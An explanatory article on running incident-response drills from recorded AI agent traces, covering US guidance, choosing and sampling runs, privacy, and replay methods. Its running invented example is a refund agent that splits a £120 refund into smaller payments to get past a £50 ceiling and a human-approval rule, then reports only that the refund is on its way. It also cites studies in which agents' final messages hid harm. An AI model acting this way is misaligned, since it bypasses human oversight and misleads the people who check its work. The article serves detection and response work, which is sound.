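# Quarterly incident-response drills on production AI traces

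## What a drill on recorded AI runs is

An incident-response drill on recorded AI runs is a timed rehearsal for the people who would have to handle a failure by one of their organisation's AI agents. They practise on the record of something such an agent really did. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as looking up an order, sending a message or paying out money. Security teams have rehearsed breaches and outages for decades, often using invented scenarios. A recorded run comes from the organisation's own systems, so responders have to work with the logs they would have in a real incident, including any gaps.

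Little has been published on this exact practice. Its parts are better documented: government guidance on exercises, engineers' practice of re-enacting past outages, and a growing record of AI agent incidents. The case for combining them is mostly inferred from those parts.

### One trace, and the words for it

In an invented example, an online shop has an AI customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop has instructed the agent to pass any refund above £50 to a human. The payment tool enforces only part of that rule, by rejecting any single payment over £50. One morning the shop's systems record the following.

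| Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:13:58 | Settings | Model version, instructions, refund tool with a £50 ceiling per payment, the agent's credential |
| 09:14:02 | Prompt | A customer reports that a £120 coffee machine arrived broken and wants the money back |
| 09:14:06 | Tool call and result | Order lookup: the order exists, the customer paid £120 |
| 09:14:11 | Tool call and result | Refund of £120: rejected, above the ceiling |
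| 09:14:15 | Model output | A note that smaller payments would go through |
| 09:14:19 | Tool call and result | Refund of £50: paid |
| 09:14:22 | Tool call and result | Refund of £50: paid |
| 09:14:25 | Tool call and result | Refund of £20: paid |
| 09:14:31 | Model output | A message telling the customer that the full refund is on its way |

The episode, from the first instruction to the last action, is one run. A trace is the time-stamped record of a run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and settings. The table shows a much shortened trace. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

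A monitor is a program, model or person that checks agent behaviour and raises alerts. This shop has no monitor on refunds, and the first alert comes at 11:44, when a finance clerk queries three payments on one order. The time to detect, counted from the first harmful action, is about two and a half hours. At 12:04 an engineer withdraws the agent's permission to pay refunds. This step is called containment, which means stopping the harmful activity and removing the access that made it possible, and the time to contain is about two hours and fifty minutes. Someone must then carry out the reconstruction, which means establishing from the records what the agent did, in what order, with what authority and to what effect.

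Replay means going through the recorded run again. A person can read it, an engineer can feed it to a monitor to see whether it raises an alert, or the team can rerun it in isolation, with a dummy payment system behind the refund tool. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), from the AI model host Hugging Face, is a public example of replay by reading. It lets visitors step through the July 2026 break-in at the company by OpenAI's agents, rebuilt from about 17,600 logged actions.

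In a drill, the shop's staff receive the trace, or the alert it should have produced, as a staged incident on a working day. They open their real dashboards, call the real on-call engineer and use the authority they actually have. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which the same people say what they would do but don't operate any system. In either format, the facilitator can release an inject, a new piece of information such as a note from finance saying that forty other orders follow the same pattern. A drill can expose delays that a discussion can miss, such as the hour it can take to revoke a credential when nobody on shift has the right to do it.

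### Where the exercises come from

A drill on recorded AI runs is a functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated operational setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes functional exercises from discussion-based tabletops in SP 800-84, its 2006 guide to exercises. That guide is separate from NIST's guidance on computer incident response, which it has published since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

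Google's engineers added disaster-recovery tests, in which they deliberately disable systems or offices to find out whether the rest of the company can cope. They also role-play outages. One engineer acts as the on-call responder while a colleague describes what the dashboards would show, often based on a real past failure. This role-play is probably the closest precursor to a drill on traces, except that the responder works from a colleague's description instead of a recorded log.

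The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the first US federal tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 experts from government and industry took part at a Microsoft facility in Reston, Virginia. The exercise covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems connected to it, and that disrupt its behaviour enough to need intervention. A second tabletop followed, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records that participants used it to test a draft playbook on AI companies and on critical-infrastructure firms that were adopting AI. The finished playbook came out in January 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, it is 33 pages long and includes a checklist for sharing information about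 what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected.

Most of CISA's listed objectives concern the exchange of information between companies and government, although CISA also wanted to examine participants' own response procedures. Participants did not have to stop a misbehaving agent. Other AI tabletop exercises have also used made-up material. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

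Several AI developers have taken part in such events. A participant writing for Cisco lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Scale AI among those at a CISA tabletop exercise. There is little public evidence that developers have committed to running drills of their own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised exercises to check its readiness for incident scenarios. OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year in its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023. Neither document mentions replaying production traces. Both companies have since replaced those versions, so they are poor evidence of what either company does now.

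### Why an agent strains an ordinary response plan

The general US guidance on incidents is the third revision of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It uses the definition from federal law, under which a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates law, security policies or acceptable use policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker, such as someone who phishes, deploys ransomware or steals credentials.

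No attacker was behind the refund agent, and nothing crashed. The agent had authority to pay refunds and used its own valid credential, and every payment passed the payment tool's check. The case could be read as a violation of policy under the second half of the definition, but intrusion alarms (for failed logins, malware or a dead server) would not go off. Anthropic and Microsoft have both argued to NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

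Valid credentials cause a second problem when several parties share them. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, points out that agents often act through a shared service account or a user's token, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. If the shop's agent and its human staff issue refunds through the same account, the finance clerk at 11:44 cannot tell that an agent is involved.

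An engineer investigating an ordinary software fault tries to reproduce it. This can be difficult with an AI incident because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as participants at a NIST workshop observed in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. If a responder sends the shop's agent the same complaint about the same coffee machine, the agent may this time pass the case to a human as instructed, and the responder could close the ticket believing nothing was wrong. When an incident can't be reproduced, the trace is the best evidence of what happened, which is a major reason to practise on traces.

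The workshop participants also pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. According to MeriTalk, they warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. In the invented trace, for example, the three payments take six seconds.

### Amend the old plans or replace them?

People disagree about whether all this calls for new response plans. In *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, Trent (2026) complains that incident response has barely changed in 35 years and that its runbooks still assume a human who reads an alert, isolates a machine and restores from backup. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultant's post, makes the narrower criticism that older plans assume a human adversary, whereas containing an incident caused by a model means correcting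 the model's behaviour.

In *AI Incident Management*, the opening slides for NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents are any different. They proposed two categories. In the first, AI under attack, someone compromises the security of an AI system. In the second, misuse or malfunction, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without such a compromise. The refund agent incident falls into the second category, as a malfunction.

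The speakers' abstracts, collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, disagree in an instructive way. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, held that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived, complex and often unlogged. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services held that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle applied to new assets, new stakeholders and new ways of failing. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that works on agent security, called both camps wrong, the one that treats AI as ordinary IT and the one that would start over. (He also publishes a newsletter under the RockCyber name, so his talk and the RockCyber post are probably not independent voices.) On his account the classical life cycle of detection, containment, recovery and investigation still applies,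 and agents open one crack in each phase:

- The signals that matter for detection move into the model's reasoning, where network and login alarms do not reach.
- Containment has to work on what the agent is authorised to do, since cutting off a segment of the network may leave its permissions intact.
- Recovery must yield evidence for governance as well as repaired software.
- Forensic work collapses unless the organisation captured, before the incident, what it needs to reproduce the run.

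All four have a counterpart at the shop. The earliest warning is the note in the model's output at 09:14:15. The effective remedy is to withdraw the refund permission. Somebody has to record who allowed the agent to resume and why. Without the settings at the top of the trace, nobody could tell which model and instructions produced the payments.

The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Saul also wrote that each phase "requires rethinking", giving the example of choosing between killing an agent mid-task, rolling back a model version and isolating a knowledge base on which other systems depend. He wants machine-learning engineers in tabletop exercises. In his slides, Saul (2026) tells organisations to build a containment decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Little of that conflicts with Lambros.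 These arguments come from practitioners whose employers sell security or cloud services, and an abstract doesn't test them, but amending the old guidance looks better supported than replacing it. That guidance has also changed over time. Nelson and colleagues dropped the circular life cycle in 2025 because incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months. They also stopped setting out detailed response procedures, saying that the details change too often for a static publication. Organisations therefore have to write their own procedures, including those for agents.

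NIST is updating SP 800-61, its incident-response guidance, to cover AI. According to MeriTalk, the plan includes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. Its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, draws on input from more than 400 participants and concludes that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that participants' recommendations included tabletop exercises on agent failures.

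### What the US agencies recommended in October 2026

The most specific official text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to do so in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

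The agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define a task's scope or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

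The refund trace mostly fits the definition. Nobody told the agent to split the payment, and doing so sidestepped a rule that left the decision to a human. Whether £120 is "significant" is less clear, but the same behavior across four thousand orders surely would be. If the payment tool had refused a second refund on the same order, the event would have been a near miss. If the customer's message had carried hidden text ordering the split, the agencies would count the action as instructed and the event would fall outside the definition, although the shop's responders would have much the same work to do.

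Practice 2.1 recommends that organisations agree on indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organisation has to devise its own scale. Practice 2.2 recommends "drills and simulations" that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but doesn't specify how often to run them or what material to use. Quarterly drills on recorded runs are one way to carry out the recommendation, but the agencies haven't endorsed either the quarterly schedule or the use of recorded runs.

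The later practices supply much of what such a drill needs. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, they include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct an agent's trajectory (the sequence of its steps), its tool calls and its reasoning, and preserving rejected actions as well as completed ones. In the refund case, the rejected £120 payment explains the three entries that follow. The agencies also suggest replaying an incident's trajectory before restart to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. This is the closest official guidance comes to a drill on recorded runs, but it tests controls rather than people.

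Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the test environments of AI models, but stresses that it is voluntary. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", which would include a shop with a refund agent. The law firm expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark even though they are voluntary.

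An executive at the security vendor Mitiga objects to that focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He says the monitoring practice lists the model, the harness, the host and the network but omits the identities, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this point, but it is a fair one for deployers. The shop's refund permission is part of that omitted layer, and the agent could not edit the payment provider's log of the three refunds.

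## Choosing the runs, the scenario and the interval

A drill needs a clear purpose before anyone chooses a run for it. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks every client why it wants one, Hurley reports in the trade outlet IT Brew. He looks for a specific weakness, such as a poor plan for crisis communications, and sets measurable objectives. Brian Donohue of the security company Daylight Security told Hurley that teams without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Both men were speaking from experience about ordinary tabletop exercises, but their advice also applies to drills on AI traces, where an organisation with thousands of recorded runs can easily pick one because it makes a good story.

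To test whether anyone would notice split refunds within an hour, the shop with the refund agent needs a run that contains them. Almost any run, even one without errors, will do for checking whether its logs record the agent's instructions.

### Four sources of material

For a drill, an organisation can use a past incident, a near miss, an ordinary run drawn at random, or a real run with an inserted fault. Comparing these options relies mostly on reasoning about how each record is produced, with a few figures from AI incidents and cloud services.

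Past incidents make the most realistic drills. The facilitator knows how events turned out and can compare the responders' reconstruction with the investigators'. Drilling on a past incident is also the natural way to check that the repairs made after it work. But staff who lived through the incident remember the answer, and a list of past incidents includes only those somebody noticed. TechRadar relays Anthropic's statement that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so nobody could have picked that run from such a list during that time.

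With a near miss, responders have to work out what stopped the agent and whether the same thing would stop it again. If the shop's payment tool had refused the second £50 refund, they would need to find out whether the cause was a deliberate check on repeat payments or a chance timeout. NIST, NSA and CISA note that near misses may reveal weaknesses in the processes for preventing, detecting or responding to control incidents. However, the facilitator has to invent the harm, because no money went missing and no customer complained.

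Near misses are also hard to collect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries watch for them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Each organisation therefore has to keep its own file. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that a near-miss record cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Those headings would also work as an index for choosing drills.

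Searching the logs for rejected tool calls may return mostly noise. The software company Sentry reviews its debugging agent's conversations every day. Its *Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines* reports that 83 conversations in one sample of 400 contained at least one tool error, and that most of these were retries the agent had corrected by itself. The refund agent's rejected £120 payment, followed by three smaller ones that went through, would probably look like another successful retry.

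Every flagged run set off a monitor, so an organisation that drills only on flagged runs is rehearsing cases it already detects. Its monitors may miss many others. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure concerns cloud services in general and may not hold for agents that exceed their instructions.

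A random draw can include unflagged runs. Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026) gives an example of what reading them can reveal. A developer built a conference assistant and asked it for famous speakers. It named people who were not in the speaker database and attributed the names to a tool. The trace showed that the tool had run, so the answer looked well founded. Only the tool's output, which listed conference tracks and no speakers, revealed the fabrication. The developer had written no check for this and doubted that anyone would think of one before seeing it happen.

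Most randomly chosen runs contain no fault, so responders can't use them to practice containment, but these runs can still test how well responders reconstruct what happened. The facilitator can give responders an invented complaint about a faultless run and ask what the agent did and on whose authority. This also gives responders the practice they need in correctly concluding that nothing went wrong.

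An organisation can alter a real run to rehearse a rare, severe incident. The facilitator then knows exactly what is wrong and when it began, which makes the response easy to time. Suppose the shop takes an ordinary £40 refund and adds two more payments to the trace. It must add the same payments to a copy of the payment provider's ledger, or the first responder to compare the two will conclude that the logs are corrupt. It must also label the altered trace so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence.

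Designers can insert only the faults they think of. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* warns that narrow detection rules miss new kinds of agent failure, while broad ones cause alert fatigue. A designer who copies the fault from an existing detection rule will learn little more than that the rule works.

### From a run to a scenario

The recorded run determines what the agent did, but the facilitator still has to decide whether the scenario involves an attacker, how responders first learn of the problem, and what obstacles they face.

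Many scenarios should have no attacker. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those incidents all reached the media and predate today's agents, so the percentage is a poor forecast for any one company. It still helps correct for published guidance that focuses on attacks. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, counts model drift and harmful outputs as incidents, but all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks, such as training-data poisoning. A team that took its scenarios from those playbooks would never rehearse the refund case.

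Since people report so many incidents, some drills should open with a clerk's query or a customer's complaint instead of an alert. Hurley also passes on advice to add realistic obstacles, including time limits and failed tools. One consultant's list for utilities includes a chief information officer stuck in a lift and a cyberattack during a storm. An organisation that drills on recorded runs can often take obstacles from its own history. For example, if the refund dashboard was down for maintenance on the morning of the run, it can be down in the drill too.

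### How many runs to sample

Suppose a fault in the shop's logging drops the tool results from 5% of its traces. If runs are chosen at random and are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs is missing its tool results is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That chance reaches 95% at *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 runs are needed. The number rises quickly as the share of affected traces shrinks.

| Share of runs with the gap | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
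|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Four drills a year, each on one random run, would have only a 19% chance of including a run with a gap that affects 5% of runs. It is more practical to draw 59 runs beforehand, check each for missing entries and stage the drill on one of them. If all 59 are complete, the shop can be fairly confident that the gap affects no more than about 5% of runs, though it may still have a rarer one. This assumes that the checker recognises the gap every time. A checker who overlooks one gap in five would need to check 74 runs for the same confidence.

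Sampling on this scale finds common faults in the logs but won't reliably find rare misbehaviour. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that one AI lab disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, citing an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust. At that rate, 59 random runs would miss every incident more than 99% of the time, and it would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including one. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review, and at that rate 36 runs would give the same 95% chance. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do. Neither rate is much help in estimating how often a shop's refund agent will misbehave.

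Independent runs are hard to obtain, which is the reason for sampling within groups. Fifty-nine runs from a single Monday morning may share one customer, one tool and one version of the agent, and would then provide little more evidence than one run. Logging faults also tend to cluster, because a fault usually occurs in one tool's connection or one software release.

If refunds make up 2% of the shop's runs and half of the refund runs lack their tool results, then 1% of all runs have the gap. A simple random sample needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the gap. If the shop samples only refund runs, five give a 97% chance. Sampling by agent version helps for the same reason. When a new version handles 1% of traffic, a random sample of 59 runs has a 55% chance of including none of that version's runs. Sampling by customer makes sense where contracts or settings cause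 the shop to record different data for different customers.

Targeted samples find gaps only where somebody thought to look, and they don't yield an overall rate unless the analyst reweights them, so it is worth keeping a few runs drawn from the whole pool. A run that left no trace can't come up in a draw from the trace store. For refunds, the shop can draw from the payment provider's list instead and look for the matching traces. The executive writing in TechRadar makes a related recommendation to keep the receiving system's log out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

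### Privacy at the point of selection

Traces contain whatever customers typed, which may include an address or a medical reason for returning a product, and can also contain passwords and access keys. Choosing runs exposes this data before the drill begins, because somebody has to read the candidates. A random sample of 59 means opening the conversations of 59 people who did nothing unusual. A script can do much of the screening by checking, without displaying the text, that each trace has its settings, tool results and credential identifier. One authorised person can then read the few runs that might suit the drill.

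Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for another that is incompatible with the first. A customer who asks for a refund isn't offering her conversation for staff training, but using it to test whether the shop can trace its own refunds is arguably close to the original purpose. Showing it to a visiting consultant is harder to defend. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the US agencies' call for preserved evidence with their duties on privacy and data minimisation before an incident occurs. Choosing drill material makes companies address this early, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

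The shop can redact the trace, but careless redaction can remove evidence the drill depends on. If the shop blacks out every order number in the refund trace, responders can no longer see that the three payments belong to one order. Replacing each order number with its own made-up code, used wherever that number appears, preserves the link. The shop must also remove any access key from the trace, and should cancel the key if it still works, but it has to leave a label such as "refund key A" so that responders can tell which credential the agent used.

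The customer's message is the hardest part to redact, because whether the event counts as a control incident depends on whether that message held hidden instructions. A redactor who shortens it to "customer requests refund" deletes the evidence needed to decide. A trace redacted with consistent codes still needs restricted access, because Sidhu and colleagues caution that research on de-anonymisation attacks bears on pseudonymised data.

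Some contracts forbid the shop or its model supplier from keeping any conversations. The shop may still be allowed to keep times, tool names and amounts, which is enough to rehearse containment but not to study why the agent acted. It can also write a synthetic trace to test who has the right to stop the agent, but an invented log has only the gaps its writer put there, so the drill loses the main advantage of recorded runs. As a compromise, an employee can pose as a customer, place a test order and send the complaint to the live agent. This run goes through the real logging and contains no customer's data, although the agent may make no mistakes in it.

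### What the rules require, and how often

The clearest requirement comes from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. According to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of version 4.0.1, a business must review its security incident response plan at least once every 12 months and test it, "including all elements" the standard lists for such a plan. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* gives the same interval and recommends testing the plan with game days, which are practice incidents. Under the standard, each business uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to train responders. A refund drill could form part of the yearly test, but it would probably not cover every element by itself.

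US health law is less definite. Hurley writes that the health privacy law HIPAA requires regular testing of response plans. But the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists written procedures for testing and revising those plans among the requirements of its proposed new Security Rule, which suggests that the present rule is less explicit. The law firm Cline Williams adds that the proposal would require testing certain security measures at least every 12 months. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) reported that the department planned to finish the rule in May 2026. In mid-2026 the existing rule still applied and the new requirements were not enforceable, according to Bright Defense's *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock*.

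Article 11 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022 requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their response and recovery plans at least yearly, and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. None of these regimes sets a quarterly interval, and each either predates the particular problem of agents or does not address it.

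### The case for a quarter, and against it

The quarterly interval is a convention among practitioners, and an organisation that chooses it should not present it as a research finding. Digital Applied's *Agentic Workflow Incident Response* (2026) says that the teams that recover fastest rehearse their runbooks quarterly, and calls this a consistent pattern across post-incident reviews. It doesn't identify the reviews or cite any study that compares three months with another interval. Digital Applied also sells its playbook to clients.

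A quarterly interval is a defensible convention. On-call staff and their access rights change over a few months, and a drill with a fixed date is more likely to go ahead during busy periods. Three months also leaves time to repair what the last drill exposed. A drill held before those repairs are finished mostly measures known failures.

Agents don't change on the same schedule as quarterly drills. If the shop drills in early January and raises the refund ceiling from £50 to £500 a week later, its staff go almost three months without rehearsing a failure that could cost ten times as much per payment. A new model, tool or permission is a better reason to drill than the end of a quarter, but a company that updates its agent every fortnight can't assemble its responders each time. A workable threshold is a change that enlarges what the agent can do, alters who can stop it, or affects what the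 logs record. According to National Law Review, the US agencies already recommend a structured risk assessment before deployment, and that assessment could include the decision whether to drill.

Automated replay can check smaller changes with no people present. Sentry's routine comes close to this. Every morning a Claude model reads around 800 of the previous night's conversations, samples some that had errors and some that looked fine, judges whether the agent's conclusion matches its reasoning, and files tickets for new problems. No quarterly exercise could cover that many runs. However, Sentry sells the tracing product involved, and its account does not include the number of faults the reviewing model missed. The US agencies advise incident investigators to have people verify key facts and to cross-check with models from a different family, which seems sensible here too.

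Automated replay does not give practice to the people who must act on an alert, and it may reduce the practice they get. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. As AI tools take over those incidents, he argues, engineers are left with only the hard cases and less experience for handling them. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, raises this as a concern from practice, not as a measured effect. If he is right, an organisation that automates more of its daily checking needs human drills more. It can build those drills from the runs that the automated reviewer found hardest to judge.

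## Replaying a recorded run

Once the shop has picked a run, the facilitator decides how much of it to execute again. The four methods below range from executing nothing to repeating the whole task in a copy of the shop's systems.

| Method | What runs again | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace in time order | Nothing | What did the agent do, and with what authority? |
| Feeding the trace to monitors | The monitors | Would today's monitors raise an alert, and at which entry? |
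| Rerunning the agent on recorded tool results | The model and its harness | Would the agent choose the same actions on the same information? |
| Rerunning the agent live in an isolated copy | The model, its harness and copies of its tools | What would the agent do now, and would the controls stop it? |

The refund run is invented, so applying these methods to it relies on reasoning. The measurements come from software experiments, offline reconstructions of reported AI incidents, and OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face.

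### Reading the trace in time order

A reader starts with the settings, then uncovers the entries one at a time. At each entry, the reader writes down what information the agent had, what it did next and which permission it used. The reader then marks the first harmful action and the earliest entry that should have prompted an alert, and checks every payment against the payment provider's ledger.

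The order in which people read the trace affects how they interpret the payments. The finance clerk starts at 11:44 with three payments on one order, which look like a software fault that pays people twice. Someone who reads forwards from 09:13:58 sees the rejected £120 payment first, then the agent's note that smaller payments would go through, and then the three payments. Hiding the later entries also limits hindsight bias, because the note looks like an obvious warning to anyone who already knows the payment was split.

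Reading the trace can establish the order of events and, with the ledger, their effect. It is a less reliable way to learn why the agent acted, because an agent's own account is unreliable. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and let current models act in them. In 77 of 136 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 by GPT-5.6-luna, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. The refund agent's closing message, that the full refund is on its way, is accurate but omits the steps the agent took.

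Tool results may be a better place to look than the agent's own text. Wang and colleagues had a model judge 164 harmful runs. In 64 of them, the agent had read a tool result that showed the hazard but did not name the hazard in its own text before acting. The refund agent's note at 09:14:15 is unusually frank by comparison, and a reader who waits for such a note will miss many hazards.

### Feeding the trace to a monitor

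Suppose the shop, which had no monitor on refunds, has since built one. An engineer keeps the monitor's version and thresholds fixed and feeds it the trace one entry at a time, in the original order, so that it can't use the third payment to judge the first. The engineer notes which entry triggers the first alert and adds the monitor's processing time to that entry's timestamp. If the monitor is a language model, its verdict may vary between runs, so the engineer repeats the test.

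A monitor that adds up the refunds on each order and alerts above £50 would fire on the second payment, at 09:14:22, three seconds after the first. If the same monitor runs only on the hour, the alert comes at 10:00 and the time to detect is nearly 46 minutes. A monitor that reads the model's output might alert at 09:14:15, before any money leaves. All three would count as "detected", so the test result should be a time.

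Replaying a recorded run can show whether a monitor alerts on it, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked, because the recorded entries continue regardless. If the monitor blocks the second payment, the third recorded payment is no longer evidence of the agent's behavior, since a live agent might have given up or tried something else. The engineer should also feed the monitor a few hundred ordinary refunds, because a monitor that alerts on everything would alert on this run too.

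### Rerunning the agent on recorded tool results

In a replay, the model runs again, but software between the agent and its tools answers each tool call with the result recorded in the trace. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that can do this. It saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, and numbers them by occurrence. At replay, an engineer chooses which of these run live and which the program answers from the record. For example, a third call to the refund tool gets that tool's third recorded result, and the program raises an error if there isn't one.

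The pseudocode below runs the model live and answers every tool call from the trace. Chronicle's check counts the calls to each tool, so it misses a change in sequence alone. This version also compares the sequence of calls and each call's arguments, such as the order number and the amount.

```
replay(trace, agent):
    agent.load(trace.settings, trace.prompt)
    i = 0                              # position in the recorded calls
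    loop:
        action = agent.next_action()
        if action is a final message:
            return "finished", action, calls left over from i onward
        if no recorded call remains at i
           or action.tool differs from trace.calls[i].tool
           or action.arguments differ from trace.calls[i].arguments:
            return "diverged", i, action     # save it, never execute it
        agent.receive(trace.calls[i].result) # includes recorded refusals
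        i = i + 1
```

When the agent makes a call that the record does not contain, the replay stops and saves the call. It must not pass the call to the real tool or answer with the nearest recorded result. If the agent requests a £40 payment where the record has £50, and the replay returns "£50 paid", every later decision is based on a payment the agent never requested.

The engineer then looks at the saved call. If it differs only in a comment field, the engineer can set the comparison to ignore that field and start again. The new call may be safer than the original, for example because it hands the case to a human, or it may cause harm in a new way. To find out where it would have led, the team must continue in an isolated copy and label everything after that point as simulated. Finishing early is also a divergence, so the pseudocode returns any recorded calls that the agent never made.

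If the agent follows the record to the end, the shop knows that this model can make the same choices again on the same information. Repeating the replay gives an estimate of how often it does. A replay doesn't test the payment tool, because the tool never runs.

Chawla and Koul's experiment also shows that whatever a replay is supposed to test has to run live. They recorded six small failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, and wrote a repaired version of the tool for each. When they answered the first model call from the record and ran the tool live, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six cases. When they answered everything from the record, the test failed the repaired code too, because the replay returned the old unsafe result whatever the new code did. The models were simulated and each case had only three steps, so the experiment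 shows that the mechanism works, but not how faithfully it would reproduce a long run by a real agent.

Two of Chronicle's limitations would matter at the shop. The program does not yet reproduce a recorded exception, which is the error signal that some tools send in place of a normal reply. If the payment tool rejects payments that way, the replay would lose the rejection at 09:14:11 that prompted the split. Chronicle also runs any unregistered call live, so if a developer forgot to register the refund call, a replay would pay out real money.

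### Rerunning the agent live in an isolated copy

For the fullest replay, the shop restores a copy of its order database as it stood at 09:13 and connects the refund tool to a dummy payment service, keeping the same £50 ceiling. The shop gives the agent the original settings and complaint, lets it act, and reads the outcome from the dummy ledger instead of the agent's message. It then resets the database copy and repeats the run.

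Only this method shows what the agent does after a control steps in. Its weakness is that the copied environment may behave differently from the real one. For example, a dummy payment service that always responds instantly will never cause the timeout that made a real agent retry. Wang and colleagues tested destructive actions in a real command shell inside containers, because an imitation shell would hide how deletion commands interpret file paths.

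The team doesn't have to start from the beginning each time. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, cut each at its first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with one thing changed, such as a warning added or a line of the request removed. In 118 of the runs, at least one change removed the harm. The shop could do the same from 09:14:11. If it suspects that the agent got the idea of smaller payments from the words "above the ceiling", it can replace them with "needs approval by a person", keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent still splits the refund.

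### Why reruns diverge

A language model writes text by choosing each next fragment from a set of probabilities, usually with some randomness. Setting the randomness to zero helps but doesn't guarantee that a replay will match the recorded run. Chawla and Koul note that the model's computation is still not reproducible bit for bit, and one different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call later.

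Model versions change too. Wang and colleagues found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer caused harm in five reconstructions where at least four of the earlier models had. A clean rerun on a new version reflects well on that version but is little evidence of what happened on the old one. A faithful rerun needs detailed records of deployed models, data sources and other dependencies, which NIST's workshop report also stresses, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

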